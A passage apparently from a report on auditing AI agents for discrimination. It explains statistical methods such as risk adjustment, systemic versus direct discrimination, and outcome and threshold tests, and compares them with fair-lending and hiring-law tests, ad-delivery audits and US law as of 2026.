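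Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of carrying one:

| What the comparison holds constant | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
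|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 times |
| All the recorded traits | about 1.2 times |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 2 times |

Controlling for every recorded variable removed most of the racial gap in frisk rates, partly because the records included vague reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting only for the risk that a person had a weapon made the gap larger than it was in the raw data, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent of Black people and 1.7 per cent of Hispanic people). The risk-adjusted gap would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

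The regression with every trait is still useful for testing whether race directly affects treatment. In data that the researchers simulated so that race had no direct effect on frisks, this regression correctly found almost no difference in treatment. But the odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people were 1.6 to 1.7 times those of white people with the same risk, because the simulated officers responded to traits that had little to do with weapons. An auditor would have missed this disparate impact without adjusting for risk.

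Risk adjustment needs an action with one clear, measurable purpose. Officers have to search someone to find a weapon, but a borrower may pay without a reminder, so an auditor would have to estimate how much the reminder helps. The estimate also comes only from people the agent acted on, so it may be wrong for those it passed over. The police analysis begins after the stop, so it also has the problem Knox and colleagues identified, which arises when race affects whom officers stop.

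### Reputation that earlier discrimination has shaped

Earlier discrimination can lower a recipient's trust score or response rate, as in the example of customers who replied less often after months of unfriendly treatment. An audit that controls for these measures because they seem to describe the recipient's behavior then removes the effect of that discrimination from the measured gap.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, make the earlier distinction between direct and systemic discrimination precise. Discrimination is direct if a decision-maker treats people from two groups differently although everything else it can see about them is the same. The systemic part arises because direct discrimination in other decisions changed what the decision-maker sees or what the person can do. The total is the whole gap between people who were equally qualified at a starting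 point that the researcher chooses. For a selection rate:

total = A's rate − B's rate

systemic = A's rate − the rate B would have if the agent applied its rule for A to B's records

direct = total − systemic.

Suppose an agent assigns tasks to other agents and keeps a trust score for each, as in Lee's simulation. The two groups are equally reliable, but earlier bias has left fewer members of B with high scores:

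| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high trust | 70% | 30% |
| Selection rate with high trust | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate with low trust | 20% | 10% |
| Overall selection rate | 48% | 22% |

The total gap is 26 percentage points. If the agent applied its rule for A to B's scores, it would select 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 per cent of B. The systemic part is therefore 16 points and the direct part is 10. An auditor who controls for trust finds only the direct part. If the agent used A's rule for both groups, that auditor would find no discrimination, although B's selection rate would still be 16 points lower.

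The starting point can even change which group appears to face discrimination. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of three economists who study cancer screening. A nurse records each patient's history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend screening. The first economist gives doctors identical files and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds a large gap against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family history. Each economist measures something real, but only the third includes the disadvantage that existed before the appointment.

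Bohren and colleagues also ran two experiments to measure how much systemic discrimination matters. In the first, they sent fictitious applications to car-industry employers. Among applicants without experience, those with white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with Black names, while the gap among experienced applicants was only 4 points. But the gap among inexperienced applicants makes it harder for Black applicants to gain experience, and experience raised callbacks by 10 points. Combining these results with data on local vacancies and on how often callbacks lead to jobs, the researchers estimated that direct discrimination accounted for only about half of total discrimination in a second round of hiring.

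The second experiment used recommendation letters in which a language model had described men and women differently. Hiring managers offered 21 per cent higher pay to applicants with male names and letters written for men than to applicants with female names and letters written for women. When both groups had letters written for men, the difference was no longer significant. A test that changed only the name at the hiring stage would have missed almost the whole gap. A test could miss discrimination in the same way when one AI agent writes the summaries that another uses to choose recipients.

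A low reputation score can also reflect poor work, so leaving reputation out of the model doesn't fully solve the problem. An auditor can report the gap between groups with and without controlling for reputation. The difference between the two results measures the effect of past treatment only if the groups would otherwise have earned similar scores. That assumption is safe in Lee's simulation, because every score started at 0.5 and changed only through the agents' actions. A lender's customers have different histories before the agent first deals with them, so the auditor would need records of their earlier behavior.

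### Dependent actions and false alarms

Most statistical tests assume that each decision is a separate piece of evidence. An agent with memory breaks this assumption, because one early choice can influence hundreds of later ones.

Suppose an auditor has logs from 20 separate runs, each with 250 decisions about people in group A and 250 about people in group B. The agent selects about 10 per cent of people, and A's selection rate is 2 percentage points higher than B's on average. If all 10,000 decisions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.6 points, and a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, more than twice what independent decisions would produce. The standard error based on the runs is 6 ÷ √20 = 1.3 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily arise by chance.

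The auditor should therefore treat the run as the unit of evidence, or use standard errors that allow for related decisions. Fadaei and colleagues did the latter in their influence analysis by grouping each agent's weeks together. This grouping doesn't account for links between agents. All of Chirper.ai is also in a sense a single run, so another year or platform might produce different results. An operator with only one long-running agent has the same problem, because even if it divides the log into periods, the agent's memory may connect them.

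An auditor who searches for gaps in many places will also tend to find some by chance. Comparing four groups with the rest of the population, for three types of action in five regions, takes 60 comparisons. Even if the agent ignores group membership, about three will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps.

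A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor flags. In the most common version, the auditor ranks m results from the smallest p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large if group made no difference) to the largest. The auditor then finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k ÷ m, and flags the first k results. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, this method flags the first four, while the Bonferroni correction flags only the first. Kline and colleagues set the false discovery rate at 5 per cent when they identified 23 employers that discriminated against Black applicants.

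These corrections work only if the auditor counts every comparison, including the unreported ones. One safeguard is to explore half of the log freely, then test only the most suspicious gaps on the other half. The auditor should split the log by run and keep all runs involving the same person in the same half, so that the second half provides fresh evidence.

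## What do fair-lending and hiring-law tests catch?

Regulators already test real decisions for discrimination, and their methods are an obvious model for auditing agents. Most of these tests begin with people who have applied for a loan or a job. In lending, only marketing and redlining reviews cover whom the lender sought out.

### From advertisement to interest rate

US bank examiners have long worked from the FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that five federal regulators issued jointly in 2009. It has a different test for each stage of a loan:

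| Stage | What examiners compare | What an agent log would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Effort aimed at minority areas and at other areas | Search criteria, contact lists and everyone who could have received an offer |
| Redlining | Applications and loans from minority areas and from other areas | Recipients' locations and the whole area the agent could have served |
| Steering | Products offered to similar applicants | Every product open to each applicant, and the one the agent offered |
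| Approval | Rejected minority applicants and approved white ones with similar files | The file as the agent read it, the decision and any help the agent gave |
| Pricing | Rates and fees charged to similar borrowers | The terms of each loan and the pricing rules in force that day |

In a marketing review, examiners check how the lender chooses who gets pre-approved offers, what criteria it gives the companies that supply its lists, and how its telemarketing software picks whom to call. An auditor would ask similar questions about an agent's search queries. Examiners also look for signs of exclusion, such as a mailing list that omits postcodes with many minority residents. They may compare a group's share of applicants with its share of the local population, but this is a crude substitute for a selection rate, because a group might apply less if fewer of its members are looking for a mortgage.

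The tests for steering, approval and pricing cover only people who came to the lender. The manual lists loan servicing among the areas where discrimination is illegal, but has no separate test for it. To review the agent that waives late fees, an examiner would have to adapt the comparison of similar files and add the files of borrowers the agent passed over.

### Redlining and the missing choice set

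Redlining includes offering poor terms or not marketing in minority neighbourhoods, as well as refusing mortgages there. Examiners can't observe who would have applied if the lender had advertised in those neighbourhoods, so they use the local population and the lender's competitors as benchmarks instead.

Examiners start by mapping where the lender does business or could reasonably be expected to. This area can be larger than the service area the lender drew for itself, and examiners check for minority neighbourhoods just outside the boundary the lender drew. They then estimate the demand for loans in each minority area from figures such as income and home ownership. The manual warns that a poor minority neighbourhood can seem well served if examiners merge it with a larger poor area that is mostly white.

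An auditor needs a record of the people an agent could have acted on, because a log that begins with the agent's search results omits anyone the search excluded. A lender that draws its own service area can leave out neighborhoods in the same way.

The comparison with competitors uses an odds ratio. Suppose 6 per cent of a lender's applications come from minority areas, compared with an average of 15 per cent for its peers. The odds are 0.064 and 0.176, so the ratio is 0.36. If the peers draw applications from all areas equally well, this lender draws them from minority areas at about a third of its rate elsewhere. But if the peers' rate in minority areas is half their rate elsewhere, the lender's rate in minority areas is 0.18 times its rate elsewhere. If every lender avoids these areas to the same degree, the ratio is 1 and no lender looks suspicious.

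A badly chosen peer can also make an ordinary lender look guilty. The average of 15 per cent might come from three general banks at 5, 6 and 7 per cent and a specialist in first-time-buyer loans at 42 per cent. The lender under review is typical of the general banks. That might mean it is innocent, or that it and the three general banks are all avoiding the same neighbourhoods.

The manual therefore says that comparisons with competitors can't prove redlining by themselves, and that a lender can't excuse its absence from an area by pointing to other lenders that stay away. Examiners also ask the lender for its reasons and check them against its lending in other areas. If the lender says it avoids an area because house prices are low, examiners look for white areas with equally low prices where it lends.

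Peer comparisons seem a poor choice for agents because many operators may use the same underlying model, and comparing them wouldn't reveal any bias their agents share. An operator that has logged everyone its agent could have chosen doesn't need peers, because it can compare the people the agent chose with those it passed over.

### Reverse redlining and steering

In reverse redlining, a lender targets a group or neighbourhood with worse products. In 2023, the Justice Department and the CFPB accused Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer, of doing this. They alleged that it advertised in Spanish to sell plots with expensive loans, and that many buyers then lost their plots to foreclosure.

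An auditor who counts every contact as a benefit can misjudge which group an agent favours. Suppose an agent offers loans to 40 per cent of B customers at 12 per cent interest, and to 20 per cent of A customers at 7 per cent. Contact rates alone would suggest that it favours group B. The log has to include the terms of each offer, and preferably the best terms for which each person qualified.

Discrimination can also arise from how an operator divides work between agents. One of the manual's warning signs is a lender whose own branches are mostly in white neighbourhoods while its subprime subsidiary's branches are mostly in minority ones. An operator could run one agent for cheap loans and another for expensive ones. Each agent might treat everyone on its list alike, so an auditor would need both agents' logs to see that the lists differ by group.

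Steering happens after someone has approached the lender, when the lender guides people to different products because of their group. To test for it, examiners take the best-qualified minority applicants who got a less favourable product and look for white applicants who got the better one with weaker qualifications. They don't have to show that anyone lost money.

### Comparing similar files

To test approvals, examiners sample minority applicants whom the lender rejected and white applicants whom it approved. They discard applicants who were clearly qualified or clearly unqualified, because experience suggests that discrimination is more likely in borderline cases. For each reason the lender gave for rejections, they find the rejected minority applicant who came closest to meeting the standard. They then look for approved white applicants who were no better qualified, each of whom counts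 as an "overlap" that the lender has to explain.

When examiners compare applicants, they have to account for help the lender gave. Suppose a lender accepted a white applicant whose debt payments were 42 per cent of income after it counted his or her overtime pay. It rejected a minority applicant at 46 per cent without counting overtime pay that would have lowered the figure to 41. Examiners should use the 41 per cent figure, which makes the rejected applicant the stronger of the two.

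The manual treats unequal help as discrimination in its own right. In one example, a lender discusses an adverse credit record with a white couple, discovers that the record is wrong and approves the loan. The same lender rejects a minority couple with a similar problem without asking them about it. This part of the file review is the closest to an agent's choice of recipients, because the lender decides whom to help. An agent's log would need to record whom it asked for more information and whom it could have asked but didn't.

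File reviews need enough rejected applicants to compare. With fewer than five minority rejections, examiners normally test something else, but they should still pursue a stark pattern. The manual describes a lender that gives low rates to almost all of 19 male borrowers and high rates to almost all of 4 female borrowers. If a lender assigned four high rates at random among these 23 borrowers, the chance of a complete split, with all four going to the women, would be 1 in 8,855.

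### Regression and the Boston Fed study

A large lender makes too many decisions for examiners to compare by hand, so regulators also use regression. Under the manual, each agency chooses its own method. The usual model is a logistic regression, like the one for agents that review accounts separately. The outcome is approval or rejection, and the model includes a term for the applicant's group.

The most famous example is a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. National mortgage data had shown that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white ones, but the data did not include credit histories. The bank asked Boston-area lenders for 38 more pieces of information about applications from 1990. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) reported that lenders had rejected 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent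 of white applicants. Controlling for credit history, debts and other characteristics of the applicant and property reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points.

Critics found errors in the data and disputed the choice of controls. In *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, Day and Liebowitz (1998) argued that the model should have included whether an applicant's credit history met the lender's own guidelines. When they added this and dealt with suspect records, the gap largely disappeared. Defenders of the study replied that lenders had answered the question after deciding on the loan. A lender that judged minority applicants' histories more harshly would also have recorded more of those histories as failing its guidelines, so controlling for the answer could hide discrimination. Other critics wanted to look at default rates instead.

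Ross and Yinger (2002) reviewed the dispute in *The Color of Credit* and concluded that data errors and missing variables did not explain the gap, but that differences between lenders' standards were harder to rule out. Suppose two lenders ignore race, but the strict one approves 50 per cent of applicants from each group and the lenient one approves 90 per cent. If three-quarters of group B and a quarter of group A apply to the strict lender, and the rest apply to the lenient one, pooling the results gives approval rates of 60 per cent for B and 80 per cent for A, although neither lender treats the groups differently.

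The study is therefore good evidence that the recorded credit information did not account for the whole gap, but weaker evidence about any particular lender. Because it began with applications, it also couldn't detect whom lenders had discouraged or ignored. An agent log could help with the dispute over controls because it records the order of events. If an agent writes "poor credit risk" in a file and then rejects the applicant, the auditor should test the note itself for discrimination before using it as a control.

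Pricing tests can also miss discrimination because they cover only people who got a loan. If a lender requires excellent credit only from group B applicants, group B borrowers should pay less on average than group A borrowers, so equal average rates would hide an overcharge. Examiners reduce this problem by comparing borrowers with similar credit and by looking closely at prices that staff can set at their discretion, but these checks still leave out the applicants the lender rejected.

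### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators compare selection rates directly. Under their guidelines, an employer calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, the employment term for a disparity large enough to investigate. In case 1 of the lending example, the agent contacted 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, so B's ratio is 0.33.

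The four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples. Suppose an employer considers ten people from each of two groups, A and B, and everyone has the same 40 per cent chance of selection. Group B's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of group A's about one time in three by chance. In large samples, the rule can miss a difference that is too large to attribute to chance. If an employer selects 50 per cent of 10,000 people in one group and 42 per cent of 10,000 in another, the ratio of 0.84 passes the rule, although the gap is more than 11 standard errors. An auditor should report both the ratio and a significance test.

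The rule also fails for burdens unless the auditor adapts it. In the tax example, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others. If the auditor counts escaping an audit as being selected, the rates are 97.00 and 98.96 per cent, and the ratio of 0.98 passes easily, even though Black claimants were almost three times as likely to be audited. For rare burdens, the auditor should compare the burden rates directly.

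To use the rule on an agent, an auditor needs to know whom the agent could have chosen for each role or task. If a recruiting agent looks for people who haven't applied, the ratio will depend on whom the auditor counts as a possible choice.

### When pooled rates pass and single jobs fail

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 people from each group for a warehouse job and another 100 from each for a finance job:

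| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Finance | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures are perfectly equal.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led study of four million job applications, found a less extreme version of this in practice. It used records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records covered 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test.

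The researchers then tested each position separately, counting it as a failure if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6 per cent failed, and 10.6 per cent still failed after a correction to limit the false discovery rate. These positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants, and 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and these received about 15 per cent of applications from Asian applicants. Grouping jobs by occupation hid nearly all of these disparities.

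The estimate that 40,000 more applications would have advanced also comes from this part of the study. It combines 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, although PYMNTS described these applicants as qualified. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory test would have served the employers equally well. The results establish adverse impact, which can justify an investigation, but they do not establish that any employer broke the law.

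Race was missing for about 60 per cent of applicants, so many positions had too little data to test, and the researchers expect that they undercounted the problem. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In an earlier company-funded study, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been trained with constraints to avoid adverse impact. Such precautions evidently don't guarantee equal rates among the people who later apply.

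For an agent, the equivalent of a position might be a particular task, client or instruction. An operator whose agent handles 50 kinds of request should compare selection rates within each kind. Dividing the data this way makes the samples small again, so the log must cover enough time to give usable numbers for the rarer tasks.

Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no comparison between groups would detect. Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10 per cent from all four. If each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the overall average, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. Agents that share a model might likewise keep passing over the same individuals, who need not belong to any one group. An auditor would have to link the logs of several operators to find them.

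### Neutral instructions, skewed audiences

Examiners who review a lender's marketing look at where it placed its adverts. That isn't enough on a social network, because the advertiser describes an audience and the platform's software selects which members of it see the advert.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought job adverts on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. The people reached were 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier adverts, 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, and about 75 per cent Black for taxi companies. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to target Black people in some regions and white people in others, then inferred race from where the adverts appeared. In another test, they made the pictures almost transparent, barely visible to people but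 still readable by software. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that the platform's software was responding to the images before any viewer could.

These results are now old, and the platform might have predicted correctly that more men were qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a paired test to rule this out. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications at employers with different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Both adverts ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget, so differences in who was online, or in how much other advertisers would pay to reach women, should have affected both alike. On Facebook, the advert for the employer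 with more women reached a larger share of women in each of three types of job. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

An auditor could give a recruiting agent a similar pair of instructions. If 45 of the 100 people it contacts for the grocery job are women, but only 30 of the 100 it contacts for the pizza job are, the wording of the task has affected whom it chose. The auditor needs to log the instruction and the recipients' sex, but not the choice set, provided both runs search the same pool. This comparison can't detect a preference common to both jobs. An agent that contacts 30 women out of 100 people for each job would pass, even if half the suitable people were women.

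The same method can detect reverse redlining. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), the same researchers paired adverts for public universities with adverts for for-profit colleges. Facebook's owner, Meta, showed the for-profit adverts to a higher proportion of Black users.

In 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta knows who is eligible to see each advert, and in a legal settlement it agreed to build a system that compares those people with the ones who actually see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the makeup of the two groups closer. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent of them when measured by estimated race. This is essentially a test against a logged choice set,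 and it shows that such tests are practical on a very large scale.

The settlement's choice of measure weakened its result. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement counted how many times each group saw an advert instead of how many different people saw it. It also let Meta close a gap by showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group. In the paper's experiments, the system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. An auditor of an agent should count distinct recipients, because ten messages to one B customer reach only one person. The court's supervision of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026.

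### The law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped looking for disparate impact. In April 2024 they promised to apply civil rights law to automated systems (Department of Justice, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection*, 2024). A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). In August 2025 the FDIC told banks it would look only for disparate treatment (Reg Report, *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’*, 2025). In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). An agent's log might contain no such evidence even if the agent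 had avoided one group completely.

The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. They remove the "effects test", the language that had supported disparate-impact claims in lending since 1977. They also narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The CFPB says the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than statements that merely create a negative impression. According to Rouzer, the earlier version had allowed regulators to stop lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. An agent that never contacts a group makes no statement to it, so the narrower ban seems unlikely to cover disparities in which potential customers an agent contacts. Existing borrowers keep their protection against disparate treatment in servicing. A second lawsuit challenged the amendments in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit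 Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The CFPB has also dropped some of the few questions about whom a lender sought out. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that its redlining reviews no longer cover advertising that favours certain neighbourhoods, contractors that serve only some areas, or whether the lender has mapped its branches and applications. The FDIC, by contrast, added warning signs for redlining, steering and discriminatory marketing when it revised its manual, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Removes Disparate Impact from Fair Lending Reviews*. The same agent could therefore face different questions depending on which agency examines the bank that runs it.

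An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court's decision in the Texas case still allows such claims in housing, which includes mortgages. Private plaintiffs can sue even if federal agencies don't. In a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a federal judge ruled that the company can count as an employer because it does screening its clients would otherwise do (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

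States also have their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted broad disparate-impact rules in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

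New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law on auditing hiring software. It requires employers that screen applicants with such software to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race, and to publish a summary. It sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply past data from several employers, and its worked example seems to pool all of it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling hides differences between positions, as it did in the pymetrics data. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

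The law has a larger gap for agents that choose their own recipients. It protects people who have applied for a specific job, and the city's guidance says that employers don't need an audit for tools that search a résumé database, contact potential candidates or invite applications. An employer could publish an audit of the agent that ranks its applicants without ever testing the one that decides whom to invite.

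## Do the results of an agent's choices show whether they were biased?

The regulators' tests mostly compare how often an institution selected people from each group. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how the selections turned out. If a lender sets a higher bar for group B, only B's most creditworthy members will get loans, so they should repay more often than borrowers from group A. The pattern reverses when being selected is a burden. If police search members of B on weaker suspicion, searches of B should find contraband less often.

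An auditor can use the simple version of this outcome test without a record of the people the agent passed over, because it needs only each recipient's group and the result of each selection. However, this version often gives the wrong answer, and the corrected versions need more data or make strong assumptions about how the agent decides.

### Which agents have a usable result?

The test works only for actions with a clear measure of success:

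| Agent's action | Result to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a fraud check | Whether the check found fraud | Investigators may look harder at one group |
| Making a loan | Whether the borrower repaid | The result can take years |
| Sending a sales offer | Extra sales the offer produced | Some people would have bought anyway |
| Giving a task to another agent | Whether the work was good | The agent may be grading its own choice |
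| Waiving a late fee | None, unless the operator sets a goal | Success has no natural meaning |

Some customers would buy without a sales offer, and accounting for them can reverse which group appears to face a higher bar. Suppose 10 per cent of the A customers an agent contacts buy something, compared with 8 per cent of the B customers. This suggests a higher bar for A. But if 6 per cent of those A customers and 1 per cent of those B customers would have bought without an offer, the offers added 4 percentage points for A and 7 for B, which suggests a higher bar for B. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, point out that the relevant result is sometimes the difference a decision makes. This problem doesn't arise with loans, because nobody can repay a loan they never received.

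### Why averages mislead

Suppose officers search anyone, in either group, who is at least 50 per cent likely to be carrying contraband. Everyone they search in group A has a 60 per cent chance of carrying it. In group B, half of those they search have a 60 per cent chance and half have a 90 per cent chance. Searches therefore succeed 60 per cent of the time in group A and 75 per cent in group B. The outcome test suggests that officers search people in group A on weaker suspicion, although they apply the same threshold to both groups.

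The difference comes entirely from the people in B with a 90 per cent chance, whom officers would search under almost any rule. Becker's argument concerns the marginal person, whose chance is just high enough for officers to search them, but a success rate averages over everyone searched. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The outcome test can also miss real bias. Suppose the officers start searching members of B who have only a 30 per cent chance of carrying contraband, while still requiring at least a 50 per cent chance for members of A. If a third of the people they search in B have a 30 per cent chance, a third have a 60 per cent chance and a third have a 90 per cent chance, the success rate is 60 per cent, the same as for A, so the test does not detect the bias.

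*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes an early attempt to solve the infra-marginality problem with a model of driver behavior. The model assumed that drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, so that average and marginal search success rates are equal. Critics objected that drivers would have to know exactly how likely officers were to search them. People usually know even less about how an AI agent selects its recipients.

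### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues proposed a threshold test, which estimates the bar directly. For each racial group in each police department, it uses the share of stopped drivers whom officers searched and the share of searches that found contraband. But there are three unknowns (the bar, the average chance that a driver is carrying contraband, and how much that chance varies between drivers), and many combinations of them would produce the same two rates.

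To narrow down the possibilities, the researchers assumed that the chances within each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also assumed that the curve's average and spread each combine an effect for the group with an effect for the department. They let each department have a different bar for each group. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates.

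An auditor could use regions, or the clients an agent works for, in place of departments. But with only two groups, there are always two more unknowns than observed rates, however many regions or clients the auditor adds, so the answer would depend partly on the model's starting assumptions.

The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014:

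| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated bar for searching Black drivers is less than half as high. In the city of Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband 16 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against Black drivers, because it estimates a bar of 6 per cent for them and 9 per cent for white drivers. Officers may have seen suspected contraband more often before searching Black drivers. Such searches usually find contraband, so they would raise the success rate for Black drivers without raising the bar.

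The researchers checked the method by replacing race with the day of the week, and it correctly found little difference. The method is more reliable for showing which group faces a lower bar than for measuring the exact level of each bar. When the researchers counted only searches that required stronger evidence, the bar rose to 40 per cent for white drivers and 8 per cent for Black drivers. A legitimate policy could also look like bias in the test, for example if officers set a lower bar when they suspect a more serious crime and suspect such crimes more often among one group.

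### Comparing the last people selected

Another approach is to find the marginal people. Canay and colleagues examine a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who did this using the nearly random assignment of bail judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants from a group, and 12 of those released commit misconduct before trial. A more lenient judge releases 70, and 17 of those released commit misconduct. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, the 10 extra people are the marginal ones and account for the 5 extra cases, so their misconduct rate is 50 per cent. Researchers can calculate this rate for each race and compare the rates.

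Canay and colleagues show that even this comparison can indicate bias where there is none, miss real bias, or indicate bias against the wrong group. These errors arise when the decision-maker considers something besides the measured result. Bail judges, for instance, are supposed to consider how serious any misconduct might be as well as how likely it is.

A fraud agent could have the same problem. Suppose it checks any claim with an expected loss (the chance of fraud multiplied by the size of the claim) of at least $100. It then checks a $1,000 claim if the chance of fraud is at least 10 per cent and a $500 claim if the chance is at least 20 per cent, whoever made the claim. If A's borderline claims are mostly large and B's are mostly small, borderline checks will find fraud less often in A. An auditor who counts cases of fraud will wrongly conclude that the agent holds A to a lower standard,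 but counting the dollars lost to fraud would show that the standard is the same for both.

Canay and colleagues argue that the test is valid only if the decision-maker chooses within each group based solely on the expected result. Biases unrelated to race, such as one against overweight defendants, can invalidate the test, as can prediction errors that vary with some other trait. This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because the model might respond to a customer's spelling or tone.

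The condition can be partly checked, because if it holds, the marginal defendant should become riskier as judges become more lenient. In the bail study, the marginal misconduct rate seemed roughly flat for Black defendants and perhaps even fell for white ones, which casts doubt on the study's conclusions about bias. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* interprets these tests more favourably, arguing that they can show that a decision-maker isn't ranking people by an accurate prediction of the result it is supposed to pursue. An operator that told its agent to look for fraud would want to know this, even if the cause had nothing to do with group membership.

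### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a much simpler fix in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. Their test finds discrimination against a group only when selection rates and success rates both indicate it. When selection is a benefit, the group's members must be selected less often and succeed more often once selected. When selection is a burden, they must be selected more often, and those selections must succeed less often.

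The test assumes that, as the chance of success rises, the ratio of B members to A members at each level moves in only one direction. One group is then stronger overall, meaning that at any shared bar, more of its members qualify and those who qualify do at least as well on average. Under this assumption, if B gets fewer loans than A but repays more often, the lender must be holding B to a higher bar. If the bar were the same for both groups, a stronger B would get at least as many loans as A, and a weaker B would repay no more often. A lower bar for B would only add loans, and riskier ones, so it couldn't produce this pattern either.

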